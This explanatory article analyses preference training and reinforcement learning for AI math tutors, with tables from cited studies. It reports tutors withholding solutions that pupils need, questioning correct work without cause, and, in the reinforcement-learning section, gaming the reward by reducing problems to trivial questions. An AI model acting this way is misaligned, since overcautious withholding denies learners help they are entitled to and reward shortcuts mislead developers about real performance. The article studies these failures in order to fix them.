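### What experts can fix by checking a sample

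Experts can estimate how common wrong labels are by checking a sample, but this corrects only the pairs they read. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, with 2,000 for each of five types of fault. A teacher checks 40 pairs of each type and finds 20 wrong labels among the 200. The estimated error rate is 10%, plus or minus roughly 4 percentage points. Correcting those 20 labels would still leave about 980 wrong ones.

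The sample is more useful if the errors are concentrated in one type of pair. Suppose 16 of the 20 errors are in the clarity pairs and the other four types have one each. Dropping all the clarity pairs leaves 8,000 pairs with an estimated error rate of 4 in 160, or 2.5%. The number of wrong labels falls from about 1,000 to about 200.

Teachers are unlikely to find shortcut cues this way. A teacher who reads the fuel tank pairs one at a time could agree with nearly all the labels without noticing that the response containing a question is almost always the chosen one. The pattern is a property of the whole dataset, so the developer also needs the counts and the response-only classifier.

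One teacher cannot settle a label on which good teachers disagree. If two or more people judge each sampled pair separately, the developer can see where they disagree and leave those pairs out or record them as ties. A random sample can also miss rare situations. If only 1% of the pairs involve a pupil who needs the full solution, a sample of 200 will contain about two of them, so the developer should select extra pairs of this kind for the teachers to read.

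## When a tutor applies the learned rule too sharply

A tutor can learn the wrong lesson from its pairs even when the labels are correct and the cues are balanced. It can become nearly certain of a preference that teachers disagree about, though a change to the loss can limit that certainty. It can also apply a sound preference in situations that the pairs never covered, for example by questioning a pupil whose answer is right. The tutor can learn where a rule stops applying only from new situations.

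### Why a single label leads to an unlimited margin

In DPO, σ(m) is the model's estimate of how likely a rater is to prefer the chosen response. Suppose ten teachers compare two questions about the misplaced 96, and seven of them prefer the first. If the data contained all ten judgements, the average loss would be

−0.7 × log σ(m) − 0.3 × log σ(−m)

The total loss over the ten judgements is lowest when σ(m) = 0.7, a margin of log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. A larger margin would lower the loss on the seven judgements but raise it by more on the other three.

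Synthetic datasets usually contain one label per pair, so the loss is −log σ(m), which keeps falling as the margin m grows. At a margin of 6, the model estimates that about 400 teachers would prefer the chosen response for every one who would not, and a margin of 7 would still have a lower loss.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty for moving away from the reference model does not prevent this. If one response always wins, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward, and the best policy gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the penalty's weight β. Labels can be unanimous even when the true preference is not. A single label always is, and if 80% of teachers prefer one response, three independent labels will all favour it about half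 the time.

This happens because DPO in effect rewards the log-odds of being preferred. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.3%. According to Azar and colleagues, the older method with a separate reward model suffers less in practice because the reward model never fits the data well enough to produce infinite rewards.

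Real training stops long before the margin becomes infinite. For example, Petukhova and colleagues used the margins on validation data to decide when to stop. But if the validation pairs have the same one-sided labels, growing margins look like progress even when the tutor has become too certain.

Other pairs can also limit the margin. A model uses the same parameters for all pairs, so it cannot fit every pair with a huge margin if some similar pairs have the opposite label. When a full solution is the rejected response in every pair that contains one, no opposing pairs limit the margin in this way.

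### Limiting the margin

The cheapest remedy is label smoothing, which treats each label as if it had a small chance ε of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − ε) × log σ(m) − ε × log σ(−m)

With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. This requires no new data, but it treats every pair's label as equally uncertain. A margin of 2.2 is probably too low when the rejected response confirms a wrong answer, and too high when 30% of teachers would choose the rejected response.

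Limiting the margin also constrains behaviour less than it seems to, because the margin is scaled by β. At β = 0.3, the value Petukhova and colleagues used, a margin of 2.2 means training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 1,500. At β = 0.1, the same margin means a factor of about 3.5 billion.

Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), which sets a target for the gap between the two log-ratios:

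loss = (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1 the target is 5. Below it, IPO widens the gap, and above it, IPO narrows the gap again.

| Gap between the log-ratios | Effect of DPO on the gap | IPO loss | Effect of IPO on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Widens it | 25 | Widens it |
| 5 | Widens it | 0 | None |
| 20 | Widens it weakly | 225 | Narrows it |
| 60 | Widens it very weakly | 3,025 | Narrows it |

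IPO gets its target by replacing the log-odds with the probability of being preferred. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward is capped and the penalty for leaving the reference model still has an effect. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that DPO's implicit reward, unlike IPO's preferences, has no bound and can outweigh the penalty.

Under IPO, the best gap between two responses that are equally common in the data is (p − 0.5)/β, where p is the share of raters who prefer the chosen one. At β = 0.1, that is 5 for a unanimous preference and 2 for a preference of 70%. With only one label per pair, however, the target is 5 in both cases, so IPO limits the damage from missing raters' opinions but doesn't replace them.

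A fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds a constant to the reference model's existing preference. In the earlier example, the reference model gave the full solution a log-probability of −40 and the targeted question −70. IPO with β = 0.1 would close only 5 of those 30 points, so the tutor would still strongly favour the full solution. The developer would need a β below 1/60, or about 0.017, to reverse the order.

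Sonkar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on their biology tutors. At β = 0.1, IPO's accuracy was 74% for Llama, 71% for Mistral and 72% for Zephyr, which is 1 to 3 points below DPO. Tuning β raised IPO's accuracy only a little, to at most 74.9% for Llama. But accuracy here measures agreement with GPT-4's labels, not how certain the tutor is, so the comparison doesn't test IPO's intended benefit.

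Margin-aware losses account for how strong each preference is. One version subtracts a larger offset δ from the margin m when the preference is clearer, which gives the loss −log σ(m − δ). This changes how much each pair counts, but the loss still keeps falling as the margin grows. To get a finite target margin, the developer can replace 1 − ε in the smoothed loss with the share of teachers who preferred the chosen response. The target is then 0.85 if 70% of teachers preferred it and 2.9 if 95% did.

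Three opinions on each of 10,000 pairs would take 30,000 judgements and still give only four possible shares, from none to all. Asking several teachers about a sample of each type of fault, and using the average for that type, would take fewer judgements. Five teachers judging 40 pairs for each of five faults would make only 1,000.

### A rule learned only from pupils who were wrong

None of these losses gives the tutor information about situations missing from the pairs. In the mathematics data of Petukhova and colleagues, all 29,390 original preference pairs concern pupils who had made a mistake. The SFT data was broader, since 52,728 of its 199,552 tutor turns (26%) respond to a correct solution.

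The researchers measured factual soundness separately for pupils who were right and pupils who were wrong. They trained two Qwen models with four kinds of input each, and GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, with one. This gives nine comparisons between a model after SFT and the same model after DPO on the original pairs. In the table, "flag" means that the input includes a label for whether the pupil's solution is correct, and "solution" means that it includes the correct solution.

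| Model and input | Pupil right, after SFT | Pupil right, after DPO | Pupil wrong, after SFT | Pupil wrong, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, dialogue only | 60.7% | 40.5% | 24.0% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, flag | 74.6% | 76.0% | 35.9% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, solution | 67.6% | 65.3% | 28.0% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, flag and solution | 75.8% | 74.5% | 33.8% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, dialogue only | 69.1% | 54.1% | 21.5% | 42.2% |
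| Qwen3-8B, flag | 73.7% | 49.1% | 35.9% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, solution | 71.0% | 63.2% | 26.5% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, flag and solution | 78.1% | 76.2% | 39.7% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, flag and solution | 92.5% | 63.2% | 75.6% | 70.6% |

Soundness fell in eight of the nine comparisons for pupils who were right and rose in seven for pupils who were wrong. The overall average can hide this. For Qwen3-8B with dialogue only, the average rose from 46.3% to 48.4%, which combines a 21-point gain for pupils who were wrong with a 15-point loss for those who were right.

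Not all of the falls mean much. The three falls of less than 3 points could be chance, since, judging by the percentages, about 520 of the 1,000 sampled pupils were right. The Qwen3-8B run with the flag alone also seems to have gone wrong in some other way. GPT-5 put 61% of that model's errors in the category "other", which covers errors such as invented names, typos and unrelated examples, compared with no more than 8% for any other Qwen model.

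One conversation shows the rule being misapplied. A pupil correctly worked out that Tommy raises $221 by selling 43 brownies at $3 each and 23 slices of cheesecake at $4 each. After SFT, the nano model replied "Well done. Want a quick summary?" After DPO, it asked whether "23 slices of cheesecake" meant 23 × $4 or 4 × 23. The question has no purpose because the two products are the same, but it has the form of a good reply to a mistake: it quotes the pupil's problem and asks about one precise step. The model asked it even though the input flagged the solution as correct and included an instruction not to invent errors.

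The rejected responses may explain the change. In the fuel tank example, one is "Nice work! That's a clever approach." and another confirms the pupil's answer. Both are bad replies to a pupil who got 64 gallons, but a pupil who got 32 should get a very similar reply. If many pairs follow this pattern, DPO lowers the probability of praise and confirmation thousands of times without showing the tutor an example in which the pupil deserves them.

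This link is an inference, because the researchers did not train a version with pairs about correct work and compare the two. Factual soundness is also an indirect measure of unnecessary correction, since a tutor can fail it by miscopying a number while congratulating the pupil. GPT-5 was also asked to record whether the tutor acknowledged that there was no mistake, which would be a more direct measure.

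Some evidence also counts against the explanation. When the researchers repeated DPO on Qwen3-8B with 20,000 extra pairs that contained altered numbers, soundness for pupils who were right rose to 82.2%, above the 78.1% after SFT. That tutor told Tommy's pupil, "Nicely completed. Would you like more practice?" It is unclear from the description of the extra pairs whether any of them concerned correct work. If none did, the tutor improved on correct work without any examples of it in its preference training.

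Tutors trained with methods other than DPO also question correct answers. SocraticLM, which learned by imitating synthetic tutoring dialogues, asked the pupil working on the Tommy problem how much money the brownies had raised, though the pupil had already written $129. TutorRL-7B, trained with reinforcement learning, suggested taking a step back and asked what one brownie and one slice of cheesecake would bring in. When pupils were right, only 49.3% of SocraticLM's replies and 45.7% of TutorRL-7B's were factually sound. The common cause may be training in which most pupils need correcting.

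A standard evaluation can miss the problem. LoMTL, the small judge model, gave the DPO-trained nano model the best overall teaching ratings. Judging by the percentages, these ratings apparently covered only factually sound replies to pupils who had made a mistake, and no replies to correct work.

### Measuring hints and solutions after the first mistake

A tutor could also overapply the rule against giving answers and keep asking questions when a pupil needs to be told the answer. The perplexity tests by Sonkar and colleagues seem relevant here. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is for a model, averaged over its tokens. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

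The researchers compared giving a pupil a hint with giving the same pupil the solution too early. The figures below are for pupils who answered incorrectly. The figures for partly correct answers are similar.

| Model | Text | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Hint | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.70 |
| Llama | Solution | 2.04 | 2.44 | 2.45 |
| Mistral | Hint | 2.11 | 2.06 | 1.86 |
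| Mistral | Solution | 2.06 | 5.51 | 5.49 |
| Zephyr | Hint | 2.05 | 2.09 | 1.91 |
| Zephyr | Solution | 2.09 | 13.9 | 16.4 |

Before training, the models hardly distinguished between hints and solutions. SFT caused most of the change. Zephyr's log-probability for a 50-token solution fell by about 95 during SFT and another 8 during DPO. For Llama and Mistral, DPO mainly made hints more likely and left solutions about as likely as before. Mistral's difference in perplexity between hints and solutions grew only from 3.45 to 3.63 with DPO and shrank with KTO, although the researchers describe the effect of preference training on this difference as dramatic for both Mistral and Zephyr.

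These figures can't show whether the tutors withhold solutions too much. Each solution replaced the tutor's first hint, so it always came too early. A tutor that has learned to wait before giving a solution would assign it a low probability, and so would one that has learned never to give solutions.

The test would have to include later turns to tell them apart. The data should already contain suitable cases, since the tutor in these conversations may give the solution once hints have failed. For a well-trained tutor, the perplexity of the solution might be 16 after the pupil's first mistake and 3 after the fourth. If it were 16 both times, the tutor would have learned to withhold the answer whatever the pupil had tried.

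### Situations in which the preferred response changes

The most direct remedy is to write triples for several situations that call for different responses to the same problem. The examples below illustrate this with the fuel tank problem.

| Situation | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake: the pupil writes 7x − 96 = 4x + 96 | "What is left on the left-hand side after you add 12?" | The full solution, ending with 32 gallons |
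| Third failed attempt at the same step, after two hints | "Adding 12 cancels the −12, so you have 7/8x = 1/2x + 12. What do you get if you multiply that by 8?" | "What is left on the left-hand side after you add 12?" |
| Third attempt, but with progress: the pupil has cancelled the −12 and now writes 7x = 2x + 96 | "The left side is right now. What is 8 times 1/2x?" | The full solution, ending with 32 gallons |
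| Correct work: the pupil gets 32 gallons | "Yes, 32 gallons is right, and your equation matches the story." | "What is left on the left-hand side after you add 12?" |

The question about the left-hand side is the chosen response in the first row and the rejected one in two others, so the tutor can't learn to favour or avoid it without using the conversation. Similarly, the second and third rows keep the tutor from learning to give more direct help just because a pupil is on a third attempt, since the third row shows that a pupil who is making progress may still need only a question.

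Preference pairs about correct work are easy to add in mathematics. The datasets that Petukhova and colleagues used contain 3,769 correct solutions. To give correct work the same 26% share in DPO as in SFT, they would need about 10,500 more pairs, or roughly three per solution. One rejected response could cast doubt on a correct step, another could ask for a result the pupil has already given, and a third could praise the pupil but describe the method wrongly.

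Triples about pupils who are stuck take more work to write because they need longer conversations with believable failed attempts, and a teacher has to decide when hints have stopped helping. Teachers will disagree about when that is, so false certainty is a problem here too. If half of them would still ask a question after the third attempt, a single label would train the tutor towards a firm rule that teachers don't agree on.

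Razin and colleagues found that reversing the preference can also worsen likelihood displacement. The developer should therefore check whether the chosen responses become less likely, and may need to add an SFT term.

### An experiment with conditional rules

In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) tested whether preference training can teach a rule that depends on the situation. They studied how a model responds when someone contradicts it, not tutoring specifically. The model should keep its answer under mere social pressure, change it when a reliable source disagrees, and keep it when the source is no more accurate than chance.

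The researchers first used pairs whose labels depended only on the form of the disagreement. The labels favored keeping the answer under bare pressure and changing it when a source gave grounds for its claim. They then varied w, the weight of the second kind of pair. Each figure below is the share of cases in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did the right thing.

| w | Follows a reliable source | Ignores an unreliable source | Holds under pressure |
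|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67% | 52% | 16% |
| 0 | 0% | 85% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 82% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% | 56% |
| 1 | 83% | 3% | 36% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% | 31% |

Changing the weight made the model more or less willing to give way, but did not teach it to distinguish the two sources. The untrained model could do so to some extent, and this training removed much of that ability. A tutor trained on pairs that always penalise giving the answer could have the same problem. Changing the weight of those pairs would change how often it gives answers, but would not teach it which pupils need them.

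The researchers then put the missing information into the data. The model uses several clues to reach an answer and to determine how confident it should be (p). A source then claims the opposite and states how often it is right (r). The model should change its answer only if r is greater than p. For example, a source that is right 75% of the time should persuade a model that is 70% confident but not one that is 80% confident. The training cases vary both r and p, so the model can't decide correctly from either number alone.

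| Training | Share of correct decisions | Needs a better source when more confident? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | No clear pattern |
| None, but the prompt states the rule | 0.72 | Yes, unevenly |
| DPO, with both decisions for the same items | 0.85 | Yes |
| DPO, with the two decisions on different items | 0.80 | Yes |
| IPO, on the same data as the first DPO version | 0.86 | Yes |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 0.50 | No |

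DPO and IPO did equally well, which suggests that covering the right situations mattered more than the choice between these losses. The two decisions also did not have to appear on the same item, though the version with separate items scored 5 points lower. A tutoring developer would therefore not need every situation for every problem, as long as the dataset as a whole covered them in a balanced way, and the remedy would take much less work.

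The poor result for SFT may not generalize. After SFT, GPT-4.1-nano gave factually sound replies to 92.5% of pupils who were right, so SFT alone was enough for that model to handle correct work fairly well. But its input included a flag marking whether the pupil was correct, and using a flag is easier than comparing two numbers.

The learned rule had flaws that could matter for a tutor. The model's reliability threshold for changing its answer was about 0.1 too high. It handled percentages, which were not in the training data, but not phrases such as "3 of 4 cases". It also relied on what the source claimed about itself. When a separate audit contradicted that claim, the model followed the audit in 25% of cases, down from 46% before training. A tutor might likewise accept a pupil's claim that "I've tried this three times" without checking whether the conversation contains three attempts.

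In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and Yeung found that a training mix with too many examples of keeping an answer pushed the model towards never changing it. A tutoring dataset that copies ordinary lessons, where first mistakes may be far more common than repeated failures, could have the same effect.

### Sampling from the tutor during training

Developers often can't predict how a tutor will generalize a rule, but they can sample new responses after each round of training, including responses to pupils who are right or stuck. If the tutor has started asking whether a pupil meant 23 × 4 or 4 × 23, the developer can use that reply as the rejected response in a new triple, with a plain confirmation as the chosen one.

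The choice of responses to compare also affects the result in theory. Under IPO, the best gap between two responses is the difference between their average win rates against responses from the same source, divided by β. Suppose 80% of teachers prefer a targeted question to the full solution, and all of them prefer either to a remark about football. If the source produces questions and solutions equally often, their win rates are 65% and 35%, so the best gap at β = 0.1 is 3. If 90% of its responses are about football and the rest are split evenly, the win rates are 96.5% and 93.5%, and the best gap shrinks to 0.3, so the tutor would hardly learn to prefer the question. Sampling responses from the tutor avoids this as long as the tutor writes few such remarks.

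But repeated sampling can also reinforce a mistake. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to analyse this feedback loop, in which the deployed model influences the responses used in its next round of training. In tutoring, a judge that slightly favours questions could push the tutor towards asking more of them. The next set of candidates would then contain fewer plain confirmations, and eventually there might be none to choose.

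Each round also needs new responses, new labels and another training run. Sampling only new replies to a fixed set of short conversations is not enough, because those conversations may never contain the difficult situations that a tutor creates by withholding too much. For example, a pupil may have answered six questions and be no closer to a solution.

### Reinforcement learning with simulated pupils

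In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained TutorRL-7B by letting it hold whole conversations and learn from the results. The tutor started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played the pupil. The two had eight conversations of up to 16 turns about each of 10,000 mathematics problems.

Afterwards, the simulated pupil tries the problem several times, and the share of correct answers is r_sol. A judge model reads the whole conversation and checks whether the tutor leaked the answer and whether it was helpful. If every check accepts the conversation, r_ped is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The reward is

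r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

so a rejected conversation loses λ. Training then makes the tutor's replies more likely in conversations that scored above the average of the eight, and less likely in the others.

The following conversations are invented to show how the penalty works, on the assumption that the judge accepts the vague questions.

| Conversation | Pupil's later success | Accepted? | Reward at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 0.75 | Reward at λ = 1.5 |
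|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful hints | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full solution | 0.9 | No | 0.9 | 0.15 | −0.6 |
| Vague questions | 0.1 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A tutor that isn't penalized for giving the solution scores best by giving it. Adding a penalty makes useful hints score best. The first part of the reward also discourages vague questions, because they leave the pupil unable to solve the problem, whereas a preference pair that merely favors questions over solutions can't discourage them.

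The researchers used 500 new problems to measure how much the pupil's success rate rose after the conversation and how often the tutor leaked the solution. The SFT and multi-turn DPO models in the table are their own, included for comparison. They trained the DPO model on pairs of complete conversations that the judge had scored. LearnLM is a Google model specialised for teaching.

| Tutor | Gain in the pupil's success rate (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
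|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| After SFT | 8.9 | 36.0% |
| After multi-turn DPO | 16.4 | 35.6% |
| After reinforcement learning, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| After reinforcement learning, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| After reinforcement learning, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, without r_sol | 7.6 | 3.4% |
| SocraticLM | 15.9 | 40.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

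LearnLM almost never leaked the solution, but its pupils improved very little. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it may penalise leaking too heavily, which limits its use when students need more direct help. The reinforcement-learning tutor trained without r_sol shows a similar pattern. These are the clearest signs in this comparison that a tutor can withhold too much. However, the test favoured the reinforcement-learning tutors because they were trained with the same simulated pupil.

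The tutor still doesn't learn from this reward when to give the answer. Suppose hints have failed, and the pupil's success rate would be 0.1 with more hints but 0.9 with a full explanation. At λ = 1.5, the explanation scores −0.6 and another round of hints scores 0.1, so training favours the hints. Changing λ, like changing w in Yang and Yeung's experiment, makes the tutor more or less reluctant to give the answer in every situation. A developer could instead have the judge accept an explanation after several serious attempts, but would then have to define a serious attempt and check for it.

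TutorRL-7B may also have questioned Tommy's pupil because it saw relatively few correct attempts in training, though nobody has tested that explanation. Half of the training conversations begin with an attempt by the pupil that may be correct, but the researchers chose problems that Llama-3.1-8B solves at most 60% of the time, and many of them far less often. Simulating more pupils who are right would be a simple change.

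This remedy is the most demanding of the four. It needs eight conversations per problem, a pupil model and a judge, and the researchers warn that training can be unstable. With a low penalty, the tutor also learned shortcuts, such as reducing the problem to a question like "2+3=?". Success right after a conversation doesn't show that a pupil has learned. A single model played all the pupils and no real ones took part, so the experiment can't show how much help a person needs before withholding the answer does more harm than good.
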